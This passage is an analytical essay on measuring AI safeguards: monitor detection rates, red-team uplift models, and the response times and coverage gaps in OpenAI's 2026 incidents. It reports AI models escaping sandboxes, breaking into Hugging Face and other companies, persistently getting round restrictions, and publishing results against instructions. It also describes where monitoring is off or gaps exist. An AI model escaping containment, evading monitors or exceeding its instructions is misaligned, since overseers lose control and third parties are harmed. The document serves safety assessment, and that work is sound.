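A developer can measure detection with seeded tests, planting known harmful cases in the live stream without telling the reviewers. If the monitor flags 95 out of 100, the detection rate is probably between 89% and 98% for cases of that kind. The cases should enter at the same point as real activity, because a test that feeds them straight to the monitor won't show whether some real activity never reaches it.

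Drills measure how often staff respond in time. If staff stop the problem in time in 27 of 30 drills, the best estimate is 0.90, with a 95% interval from about 0.73 to 0.98. Combined with the availability and detection figures above, this means that monitoring and response together could fail to stop between 9% and 32% of problems. Each drill takes several people's time, so a developer will probably never run enough of them to get a narrow range.

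### Problems that the records don't show

A log of alerts doesn't record problems that the monitor missed. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes OpenAI's partial remedy. Small classifiers first screen the model's internal activity, and a random 5% of what they don't flag goes to a more thorough AI reviewer.

Reviewing a random sample of the cases a screen doesn't flag gives an estimate of how many problems it misses. Suppose the first screen flags 320 real problems in a month, and a reviewer finds four more in a random 5% of the unflagged cases. That suggests about 80 misses, so the screen caught 320 out of 400 problems, or 80%. Because four is a small count, the number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 200, and the detection rate anywhere from 94% down to 61%.

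The sample can only reveal problems that the reviewer recognises. OpenAI's most important training runs and the internal use of Codex, its coding agent, skip the first screen and go straight to the reviewer, so the sample doesn't measure detection in those cases.

Real emergencies are too rare to give a reliable failure rate. If a developer has two a year and handles all of them well for five years, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 26%. Drills provide more data, but people may behave differently when they know that nothing is at stake than they would in a real emergency, when stopping a run could mean losing a week of work.

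If a monitor checks 100,000 sessions a month, of which ten contain a real problem, a false alarm rate of 1% produces about 1,000 false alerts, and only about one alert in 100 is real. Diario TI, a Spanish-language news site, reports that OpenAI does not keep all alerts on at all hours because of false alarms. Only an alert from frontier training can wake someone at night. Most other alerts go out in working hours, and alerts for internal Codex use are switched off. Working hours make up about a quarter of the week, so a drill on a Tuesday morning gives little evidence of how well the controls work the rest of the time.

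Configuration errors can reduce coverage without affecting any other measurement. In October 2026, outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring and said they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Diario TI reports that they found about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. In the example above, a developer unaware of such a gap would calculate that it misses 16% of problems when the true figure is 25%.

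The last difficulty is that attackers change their methods, so last month's detection rate may already be out of date.

### A safety case based on the attacker's effort

One way to deal with changing attackers is to keep measuring how long it takes to get round the safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds a full argument on this idea. Its hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that would be dangerous without safeguards, so the developer can't use an inability argument and has to show that the safeguards keep expected harm below a set threshold.

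The attackers considered are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The safeguards include refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, account bans and payments to people who report jailbreaks. The developer also retrains the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours to resist newly found jailbreaks.

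Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. A red team then tries to get useful answers, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards). This gives a curve for each tester relating hours of effort to requests fulfilled. A second team measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban. The developer adds this time to the curves instead of repeatedly locking out the first team.

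To make the red team at least as good as the attackers, Clymer and colleagues would pay testers for success, give them no shares in the company and let them search for jailbreaks on the internet and black markets. Testers can also start with the easiest requests, which a real attacker often can't.

An "uplift model" then converts the curves into risk. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from a successful one, *f(t)* the distribution of the time *t* that attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)* the chance of success after that time. The yearly risk is

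R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates this with *p* for a world without the assistant and again with *p* for the assistant with its safeguards. The difference is the uplift. (In their formula for the world without the assistant, Clymer and colleagues print the success curve for the assistant without safeguards, apparently by mistake.)

The red team's result enters through *p*. A novice who can use *Q* answers a day needs r/Q days to work through *r* requests. Safeguards add *E(r)* days of evasion, so the novice reaches the same chance of success later:

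p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

In an invented example, novices make 20 attempts a year, each lasting 60 days, and a success causes $100 million of damage. A novice can use three of the model's answers a day. The red team's curve shows that getting 60 answers takes 40 days of evasion, so a novice gets only as far in 60 days as an unobstructed user gets in 20.

| Situation | Chance that a 60-day attempt succeeds | Expected damage a year |
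|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.5% | $10 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 5% | $100 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 1% | $20 million |

The safeguards reduce the uplift from $90 million to $10 million a year. If somebody then publishes a jailbreak that lets the novice spend only ten days of a 60-day attempt evading the safeguards, the other 50 days go towards making progress. If that gives the novice a 4% chance of success, the expected damage is $80 million and the uplift rises to $70 million, even though the company has changed nothing.

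The red team measures only one of these inputs, the evasion time. Experts use capability tests to estimate how much the unsafeguarded assistant helps. They use their judgement to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, and the attackers' patience and chance of success without help. If novices make 200 attempts a year instead of 20, the uplift with safeguards is $100 million, and no red-team result would reveal the error. The safeguards still remove eight ninths of the uplift, because *a* and *D* cancel out of that ratio. The method therefore supports a claim about how far safeguards reduce a risk much better than it supports a claim that the remaining risk is below a threshold.

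Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false and argue that developers can make all of them conservative. That seems doubtful for the assumption that the number of attempts is fixed, because a widely shared jailbreak could attract people who would otherwise not have tried, and there is no obvious upper limit on attempts to assume instead.

### Updating the estimate during use

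In this safety case, the developer deploys the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. The red team keeps working after release, and the developer adds each new result to the uplift model. If the estimate is rising toward the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case to check whether responding within a month is fast enough. Novices start attempts at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak makes all the safeguards useless. The risk rises gradually because each attempt still takes weeks or months. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, so a developer that responds within one month has time to spare.

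Clymer and colleagues call the choice of one month arbitrary, and the three-month figure depends on example values. The result also depends on when the month begins. If attackers share a jailbreak privately for ten weeks before the red team finds it, a one-month correction finishes about 100 days after the jailbreak appeared, which is too late. A month would be far too slow for harms that take only days to carry out, and the paper leaves those as an open problem.

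The weakest part of the argument concerns the developer's own conduct. The case depends on the claim that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month, but the evidence it gives is the policy requiring this, which shows only what the company intends. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response before release, and the results of such drills would be better evidence. Their claim that the safeguards will stay in place has the same weakness, because it also rests mainly on procedural commitments.

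The uplift model's developers call it a toy with very uncertain parameters, but think it is generally better than having no model. That is fair, because the model separates the number a red team can update every week from those that experts have to guess.

### Response times in OpenAI's 2026 incidents

OpenAI has published several time limits for its research systems, which can be compared with what happened in one incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects worrying activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

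In September an OpenAI model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run then failed to stop automatically, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, as NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports. OpenAI said the failure caused confusion about whether the run should have been stopped.

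| Step | OpenAI's published limit | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person has the alert | 30 minutes | about 18 minutes |
| Staff pause the activity or establish a false alarm | 30 minutes more | about 2.5 hours |
| Output ends after the order to stop | 35 seconds | Control Room not yet announced |

As in the example at the start of this section, detection worked well but the response did not. The August rule was meant for this kind of doubt. If staff had followed it, they would have paused the run less than an hour after the model got out. One incident can't show how often staff miss the limit, but a safety case that assumed a 30-minute response time would have underestimated the actual time here by a factor of about five.

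The 35-second figure is a maximum set by how Control Room stores its authorisations, not by how quickly staff react. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have stopped a job.

Whether a response is timely also depends on how quickly the harm occurs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal cyber-security evaluations. OpenAI later ran its improved monitors on the recorded activity. In this replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their closed environment and more than 30 hours before the break-in. Even a response that took two and a half hours would have been early enough. But if an alert arrived on a Friday evening and staff did not respond until Monday morning, the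 delay would be more than 60 hours.

Another OpenAI case left almost no time to respond. A model built to work alone for long periods published a result on a public website, although its instructions were to share it only inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The result was harmless, but if the post had contained a secret or a dangerous recipe, the same response would have been too late. A timely response rate of 0.90 therefore means little unless the safety case specifies which harm it applies to.

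The replay of the Hugging Face incident is encouraging but weak evidence about detection, because OpenAI ran it itself and its engineers already knew what the monitors had to find. The company had earlier tested new monitoring for the long-running model in a similar way, on a small set of past cases. The monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It also noted that the model didn't always repeat its behaviour in the replay. Such tests can show that a developer has probably fixed a known weakness, but they are much weaker evidence about weaknesses not yet discovered.

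### Would a calculation before use have included these causes?

The risk from the long-running model would have been the hardest to calculate in advance. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and OpenAI's evaluations before internal use had missed this behaviour. An analyst would probably have taken the escape rate from the earlier models. If each try in the same sandbox has a 1% chance of success, a model that stops after one try escapes 1% of the time, but one that makes 60 independent tries escapes 45% of the time. An analyst could have added an allowance for unforeseen behaviour, as Kaplan and Garrick recommend, but would have had no data for setting its size.

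The Hugging Face incident began in evaluations that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour did not cover, according to Diario TI. OpenAI could have known this beforehand, since it decides where its monitors run. A list of all activities in which models use tools, each marked "monitored" or "not monitored", would have shown the gap without any calculation. It is less clear whether a full risk analysis would have given the gap enough weight. OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs because it considered those the most dangerous. An analyst who shared that view would have assigned the evaluations a low probability of harm, and the result would have looked reassuring.

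The September incident began with a configuration error, a cause so common that any competent fault tree would include it. The tree would also include the automatic stop failing when needed, and analysts could estimate the probability of that failure from regular tests. The confusion among staff would be harder to include, but a drill in which the automatic stop is deliberately disabled might have revealed it.

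Anthropic had a comparable problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* says Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had escaped testing and breached three companies. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Here too, an analyst could have named the cause in advance but would have struggled to estimate how often it would occur. The effect of a wrong setting depends on how long it goes undetected, as with a hidden fault in a safety valve that lasts until the next test. If a developer makes one such mistake a year and finds it after three months, the control is defective a quarter of the time. Finding it within a week would reduce this to about 2%. The developer can shorten that delay even if it doesn't know how often its engineers make mistakes.

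Apart from the long-running model's persistence, the causes of the accident were ordinary ones that analysts in other industries routinely look for. A calculation before use could have included most of them, although an accident is always easier to place in a fault tree after it has happened. The probabilities would have been guesses, and the main benefit would have been to make somebody ask whether the monitors were on and whether the stop worked.

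### More data, but less stable rates

Offshore engineers found operation harder to quantify than design, partly because they lacked data on crews' daily work. AI developers have far more data on daily operation. They can plant test cases every week, which lets them track a rate even as it changes.

Suppose a developer plants 20 test cases a week and investigates whenever the monitor misses four or more. If the true detection rate is 0.95, that many misses will occur by chance in only 1.6% of weeks, or slightly less than once a year. If the rate drops to 0.80, the developer has a 59% chance of noticing in the first week and an 83% chance within two. A gas plant's shutdown valve might get one test a month, which is too few to detect a similar drop this quickly.

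However, measuring a detection rate is useful only if the rate stays stable for long enough. If detection is 0.95 for nine months and 0.70 for three months after a new model arrives, the yearly average is about 0.89, which was not the actual rate at any point in the year. Monitoring coverage at OpenAI changed several times in 2026. In July it left out the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. By mid-August the company required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on its more capable models. By November it was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools. These changes were improvements, but they mean that a record from the summer is weak evidence of how the controls performed in the autumn.

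Pauses also affect the incident record. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. A month without an escape after such a change may reflect the new isolation, reduced activity or luck, and a simple count of escapes can't distinguish between these explanations.

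Detection may also get worse without constant work. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing the long-running model but rejects monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer to models that keep trying to get round their restrictions and become better at it. He argues that only patching each failure as it appears leaves the underlying problem in place. The incidents don't prove him right, since OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but several weeks with one model provide little evidence about its successors.

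Design-stage figures also depend on conditions that change once people use the model, so these problems don't make them more reliable. In a study that OpenAI describes, models that often reasoned about what an evaluation was testing respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the ranking was informative even though the rates were inaccurate. Only operational data could show this, so a developer needs operational records even to judge its own design tests.

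The claim that operation is less quantifiable than design is therefore too simple for AI. A developer can measure a monitor's recent performance more directly than it can measure whether a model lacks a dangerous ability, but it can't assume that the same figure will hold after the next change of model, staff or attackers. Outsiders can measure less than the developer can, because OpenAI has published its response times but not its detection rates. In the example above, a monitor with a detection rate of 0.50 instead of 0.95 would miss 56% of problems but have the same published response times.

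## Combining the measurements into an estimate of harm

The 3/n bound puts an upper limit on how often a model answers harmful requests, and planted test cases show how much misuse a monitor catches. To turn these figures into an estimate of harm, analysts must also estimate how many people will try to cause harm, how often they will succeed and how much damage each success will do. Clymer and colleagues combined such figures in an uplift model for one hypothetical assistant. In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published an attempt to do the same for nine kinds of cyber-attack.

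Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps: choose scenarios, break each one into factors, estimate the risk without AI, find evidence of what the AI can do, have experts turn that evidence into new values for the factors, and combine the values by simulation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, carry out these steps for cyber-attacks. For each scenario they calculate

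expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

once without AI and once with it, to find the uplift.

### Scenarios and a baseline without AI

A scenario combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. SaferAI's example categories give 560 combinations, many of them unrealistic, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence company. SaferAI kept nine, ranging from an amateur diverting a firm's invoice payments to a leading state's hackers stealing missile designs. It favoured attacks that were already common, which makes the baseline easier to estimate but leaves out attacks that only AI would make possible.

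They then split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or moving through it. They include a step only if the attack would fail without it. The chance of success is therefore the product of the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the previous step succeeding.

SaferAI documents one scenario in full. A gang of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company through a flaw in an internet-facing system, steals its data, encrypts its computers and demands a ransom. To count such gangs, the analysts start with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by others. They assume that about 200 of these are gangs of the right size, that 80 of those attack companies of this size, that 32 of those both steal and encrypt data, and that about 29% of those get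 in through software flaws, which leaves roughly ten gangs. With other plausible shares, the estimate ranges from one to 40.

The analysts had three estimates of how many attempts a gang makes each year: 150 based on its working time, 350 based on known successes, and 400 based on the income it would need to stay motivated. They chose 200, with a range of 75 to 500. The baseline probabilities for the steps that can fail are as follows.

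| Step | Most likely value | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Get in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Explore the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Move to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collect valuable data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the systems | 80% | 60–90% |
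| Get the victim to pay | 30% | 15–50% |

Multiplying the most likely values for the first nine steps gives about a 6.4% chance of completing an attack. Ten gangs making 200 attempts each a year would complete about 128 attacks and collect about 38 ransoms. Small improvements compound along such a chain, so an AI that made each of the nine technical steps 5% more likely to succeed (63% instead of 60%, for example) would raise the chance of completing an attack by 55%.

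The inputs also depend on one another in ways the final number doesn't show. The analysts got 350 attempts by dividing about 35 known successes per gang by an assumed success rate of 10%. At a rate of 6.4%, the same reasoning gives nearly 550 attempts. Anyone who corrects the success rate should therefore also correct the number of attempts, because the evidence is about their product, the number of successes.

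### From benchmark scores to damage

Evidence about the AI comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. SaferAI looked at more than 20 and chose Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Neither tests social engineering (manipulating people), though one of the nine scenarios is a phishing fraud that depends on it.

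SaferAI ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. It then asked experts, in effect, "If this is the hardest task the AI can do, how likely is the gang to get in with its help?" The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. After discussing their answers, they gave a second set.

SaferAI approached 43 cyber-security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, so SaferAI used human experts only for that scenario. For the other eight scenarios, it had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cyber-security experts. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

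For the simulation, the analysts fit a probability distribution to each estimate. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of expected yearly damage. Using one expert per repetition matters because someone who expects AI to help attackers a lot at one step probably expects the same at others. Mixing experts within a repetition would average out the differences between them and make the result look more certain.

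The spread of this distribution reflects only the experts' uncertainty about the *average* yearly damage. It does not include random variation from year to year, so a 10% probability that average damage exceeds $1 billion is not a 10% probability of losing more than $1 billion next year.

### What the cyber models found

Murray and colleagues compared three cases: no useful AI, the best AI systems as of October 2025, and a hypothetical AI that can do every task in both benchmarks. In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the 2025 systems than with no useful AI. The amateur phishing scenario had the largest relative increase. Damage was generally much higher still with the hypothetical AI. No single factor explained the increase across scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

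In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state, the 2025 systems lowered expected damage. One possible explanation, given by the AI estimators, is that current tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The estimators often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower the average even if the best guess rises.

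For quantities such as the number of gangs, SaferAI uses a distribution with the mean

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the baseline limits are 1 and 40 gangs and the most likely number is 10, the mean is 13.5. If an estimator gives limits of 8 and 14 for gangs with AI, and 11 as the most likely number, the most likely number has risen by a tenth but the mean has fallen by nearly a fifth, to 11. A reviewer who saw only the final damage figure might conclude that AI reduces the number of gangs.

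The human and AI estimators can be compared on the one scenario that both assessed. The AI estimates of probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but the AI estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times as large as the AI estimate. If the humans were right, the other eight models may greatly understate the uplift. But the humans weren't fully reliable either, since one apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value only a third as high, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

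The models make it plausible that AI raises the damage from most of these attacks, but they don't establish by how much. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They recommend using the models for comparisons, such as which attack steps defenders should guard against first.

### The safeguards that the models leave out

A developer's safety case needs to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. SaferAI's cyber models do not estimate this, as the factors they vary show.

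| Element | Treatment in the cyber models |
|---|---|
| The AI's capability | Varies, according to the benchmark tasks it can do |
| Attackers, attempts, success and damage | Vary with the AI's capability |
| The victim's security | Fixed at a typical level for each scenario |
| Refusals and other limits on access | Absent, because attackers have full use of the AI |
| The developer's monitoring and account closures | Absent |
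| New defences against AI-assisted attacks | Absent |

Murray and colleagues left safeguards out of their risk models because people could still jailbreak even the best AI models, so determined attackers could reach most capabilities. They left out new defences because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. Both choices are reasonable for a cautious first estimate, but they mean a developer can't use the risk models to estimate how much a better classifier or a faster response team would reduce harm.

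They suggest adding one more factor later, the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. This would be an improvement, but a single factor would treat access as all or nothing, when monitoring often cuts off someone who has already had some help.

### Estimates in bands

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) use coarser numbers in their framework for Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI. As Murray and colleagues describe it, analysts examine a model's capabilities, its knowledge and what its deployment allows it to do, and then trace paths from there to harm. They place each scenario in a table with ten levels of risk, using bands for severity and for likelihood. Severity runs from marginal to globally catastrophic, and the bands are wide enough to span orders of magnitude. The likelihood is

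P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose analysts judge these probabilities to be 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. The product is 0.001, so they would report the band around one in 1,000. Because all three inputs are guesses, reporting a band is more honest than reporting 0.00100. But if each guess could be wrong by a factor of three, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27, so a band whose top is ten times its bottom may be too narrow.

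SaferAI's longer chain is more useful for finding which step matters, while the three-part formula is quicker to apply to many scenarios. The formula has no separate terms for refusals or monitoring, though an analyst could include refusals in the second term and monitoring in the third. Murray and colleagues warn that the framework can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

### A worked example with two safeguards

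An invented example of fraud shows how safeguards would enter the calculation. Without AI, criminals make 100 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $2 million. An AI model without safeguards attracts more criminals and makes them more effective, so there are 150 attempts a year and 8% succeed. The developer adds refusals that prevent 70% of the excess damage and monitoring that prevents 80% of the rest.

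| Situation | Calculation | Damage a year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 × 0.05 × $2 million | $10 million |
| Unprotected model | 150 × 0.08 × $2 million | $24 million |
| Excess caused by the model | $24 million − $10 million | $14 million |
| Excess after refusals | $14 million × 0.30 | $4.2 million |
| Excess after refusals and monitoring | $4.2 million × 0.20 | $0.84 million |

The safeguards apply only to the excess of $14 million. Multiplying the whole $24 million by 0.30 would give $7.2 million, which is less than the $10 million without AI and would wrongly imply that releasing the model reduced existing crime.

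The calculation is linear. It makes the simplifying assumption that each safeguard removes a fixed share of the excess. For refusals, this holds if they stop 70% of both the original criminals and the newcomers, and everyone they stop behaves as if the model didn't exist. Of the 100 original criminals, 70 then continue at the old success rate, and 35 of the 50 newcomers give up. The remaining 45 criminals use the model and succeed 8% of the time. Total damage is $14.2 million, which is $4.2 million above the baseline and matches the linear calculation.

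But the 35 newcomers may go ahead without the model if they have already set up fake companies and bank accounts. At a 5% success rate, they would cause another $3.5 million of damage, raising the excess after refusals to $7.7 million. Some might also switch to another company's model, in which case the first developer's refusals would reduce the total harm to society even less.

### Why dependence matters more than a precise percentage

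The $0.84 million figure also assumes that monitoring works as well on criminals who get past refusals as on criminals in general. That is unlikely, because those who get past refusals tend to be more skilled.

Suppose beginners would cause 70% of the excess damage and skilled criminals the other 30%. Monitoring stops about 97% of the beginners' damage and 40% of the skilled criminals', or 80% on average. Refusals stop all the beginners and none of the skilled criminals, so they prevent 70% of the excess damage and leave 30%. A developer that tested each safeguard separately on the full mix of criminals would correctly measure both averages. But only skilled criminals get past the refusals, and monitoring stops just 40% of their damage. The remaining excess is $4.2 million × 0.60, or $2.52 million, three times the first estimate.

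More precise tests of each safeguard would not reveal this error. Let *r* be the share of the excess that gets past refusals and *m* the share that monitoring would miss if it faced the full mix. The share *s* that gets past both can be anywhere in the range

max(0, r + m − 1) ≤ s ≤ min(r, m)

With *r* = 0.30 and *m* = 0.20, *s* lies between 0 and 0.20, so the remaining excess is between $0 and $2.8 million. Multiplying *r* by *m* gives 0.06, which is correct if the safeguards fail independently. With skilled criminals, *s* is 0.18, close to the worst case of 0.20. To narrow the range, the developer must test the monitor on cases that got past the refusals.

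Ordinary errors in the inputs do less damage in this example.

| Change to the first estimate | Remaining excess a year |
|---|---|
| None | $0.84 million |
| Each success costs $2.2 million instead of $2 million | $0.92 million |
| Refusals leave 35% instead of 30% | $0.98 million |
| Monitoring stops 75% instead of 80% | $1.05 million |
| All three errors together | $1.35 million |
| Monitoring stops only 40% of what gets past refusals | $2.52 million |
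| Monitoring lapses completely | $4.2 million |

If harm were reported in tenfold bands, $2.52 million and $4.2 million would both fall in the "$1 million to $10 million" band, so a reader couldn't tell weak monitoring from no monitoring.

A common-cause failure can be worse than a lapse in monitoring alone, which leaves the refusals working. Suppose refusals and monitoring both rely on the same classifier, and a faulty update disables it. While the fault lasts, the model is unprotected and the excess runs at $14 million a year. Twenty-two such days a year would add about $0.84 million, slightly more than the other 343 days together. Raising the monitor's normal performance from 80% to 90% would halve the damage only on the days when the classifier works. The developer would gain more by separating the two safeguards or by finding the fault sooner.

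SaferAI's estimate of the number of ransomware gangs ranges from one to 40, and an error of that size would outweigh any of the dependence effects in the fraud example. But as in Clymer and colleagues' model, the number of attackers doesn't affect the share of the excess that the safeguards remove. The developer can test for dependence, which does affect that share.

SaferAI's method allows for some dependence. Each step's probability is conditional on the previous step, and analysts can add a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, as a variable that affects several steps at once. However, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, though a more promising crime should attract more criminals. The expected number of successes is

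E(N × P) = E(N) × E(P) + Cov(N, P)

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the chance of success and the covariance, Cov, measures how far the two rise together. Suppose the analysts can't tell whether the unprotected model will be useless to fraudsters, with 100 attempts at 5%, or very useful, with 200 attempts at 11%. If both cases are equally likely, the averages are still 150 attempts and 8%, which multiply to 12 successes. But the true expectation is the average of five and 22, or 13.5. Expected damage rises from $24 million to $27 million, and the excess from $14 million to $17 million.

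### Checking the estimates against events

An analyst can check the arithmetic much more easily than the inputs. Murray and colleagues note that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI, but argue that numbers at least make errors easier to detect. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses don't change, something in the model is wrong, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage is hard to refute.

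This works only for large effects. Affiliates of LockBit, once the most active ransomware group, received an average of about $30,000 per ransom in 2024 and about $5,000 in 2025, according to figures in SaferAI's cyber paper. Police had disrupted the group in early 2024. If AI had doubled the average ransom over the same period, the sixfold fall would have hidden the increase. Victims also hide attacks to protect their reputation, and criminals don't publish their failures, so even the baseline is hard to check.

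The checks SaferAI did carry out mostly concern consistency. In one, the analysts secretly changed three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, before sending all twelve to an expert reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. This is good evidence that he read carefully and could spot a bad estimate, but weaker evidence that the other nine were right, because he had seen SaferAI's values before judging them and may have stayed close to them. Another check found that the AI estimators gave similar answers whether they worked from Cybench or BountyBench scores, though both sets of answers could share the same error.

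It is also unclear whether splitting the problem into so many factors makes the total more accurate. Someone could instead describe the AI to the experts and ask how much yearly damage they expect. Murray and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. An expert who judges a whole stage of an attack can allow for routes that no analyst has listed, but experts who judge small steps may each imagine a different route, so the product of their estimates may not correspond to any real attack. The longer calculation does let critics see which number they disagree with. Only comparing both methods' estimates with later losses would show which method predicts better.

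Rare disasters are even harder to estimate. If one fraud in 1,000 cost $2 billion instead of $2 million, the average cost per fraud would double to about $4 million, but someone who studied 100 past cases would have a 90% chance of seeing none of the expensive ones. Murray and colleagues accept that experts can't easily estimate such extremes by intuition and recommend modelling them separately. Otherwise, the estimate of expected damage may be too low because it misses the disasters that matter most to a safety case.

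### Should a number decide?

Researchers disagree about how much authority such estimates should have. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a companion to SaferAI's other two papers, outlines a strong role for the estimates. In one proposed arrangement, regulators would require developers to model risks, including the dependencies between events, and independent experts would audit the models. Regulators would then compare the results with preset limits before certifying a system for deployment.

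Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cyber-security, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilistic estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. They want the same for AI. In the fraud example, the developer might have to keep the excess below $1 million a year and also prove that the model can never transfer money without a bank's separate approval.

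The second requirement is attractive because it needs no estimate of how many criminals there are. For the gravest AI risks, though, nobody knows how to give such a guarantee, because developers train current models instead of specifying their behaviour by hand. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge this and call for research into systems that developers could prove safe. If that research takes ten years, regulators will until then have to handle the worst events with either estimates, which are least reliable for those events, or strict rules, which give less assurance than a guarantee.

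*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) proposes that risk estimates should inform decisions without determining them. With a limit of $1 million in the fraud example, the first estimate of $0.84 million passes and the estimate for skilled criminals, $2.52 million, fails. Under a strict threshold, a developer could get the result it wanted by choosing which assumption to make about dependence. Under the paper's approach, the gap between the two estimates would be a reason to test the monitor on people who get past refusals before anyone decides.

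Their approach is better for now, mainly because SaferAI itself advises against basing decisions on its exact figures. Its weakness is that a developer who only has to consider the estimate can go ahead however high it is, which is why regulators in other industries set limits. A regulator could reduce that danger by requiring the developer to publish the estimate, its range and the assumption that affects it most, and to explain any decision that goes against the estimate.

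A limit on harm to society as a whole would raise a further problem, because analysts model only some scenarios. Suppose a regulator tolerates $1 billion a year of extra cyber-crime from a new AI model and believes that the nine modeled scenarios account for a fifth of the total. The limit for those scenarios is then $200 million. If they actually account for a tenth, the limit should be $100 million, and an AI model that passed with an estimated $150 million of harm should have failed. Murray and colleagues say that covering much more of the total without losing accuracy would take many more risk models.

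The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on the companies that sign it to model systemic risks, as Touzet and colleagues report. These risks include cyber-attacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Touzet and colleagues count qualitative and banded estimates as risk modelling too, provided that they come with a detailed account of how the harm would arise. On that reading, a developer could model the fraud example without probabilities or a dollar figure, as long as it described who gets past the refusals and what the monitor would do about them.

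## What qualitative methods contribute during operation

A developer can describe how a model might cause harm without giving a probability. While the model is in use, these descriptions can help staff find hazards left out of the calculations, set the conditions under which the safety case holds, and judge whether those conditions are still met. Measurements also help with the last two tasks, but they don't fill in branches missing from an event tree.

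### Finding hazards with STPA

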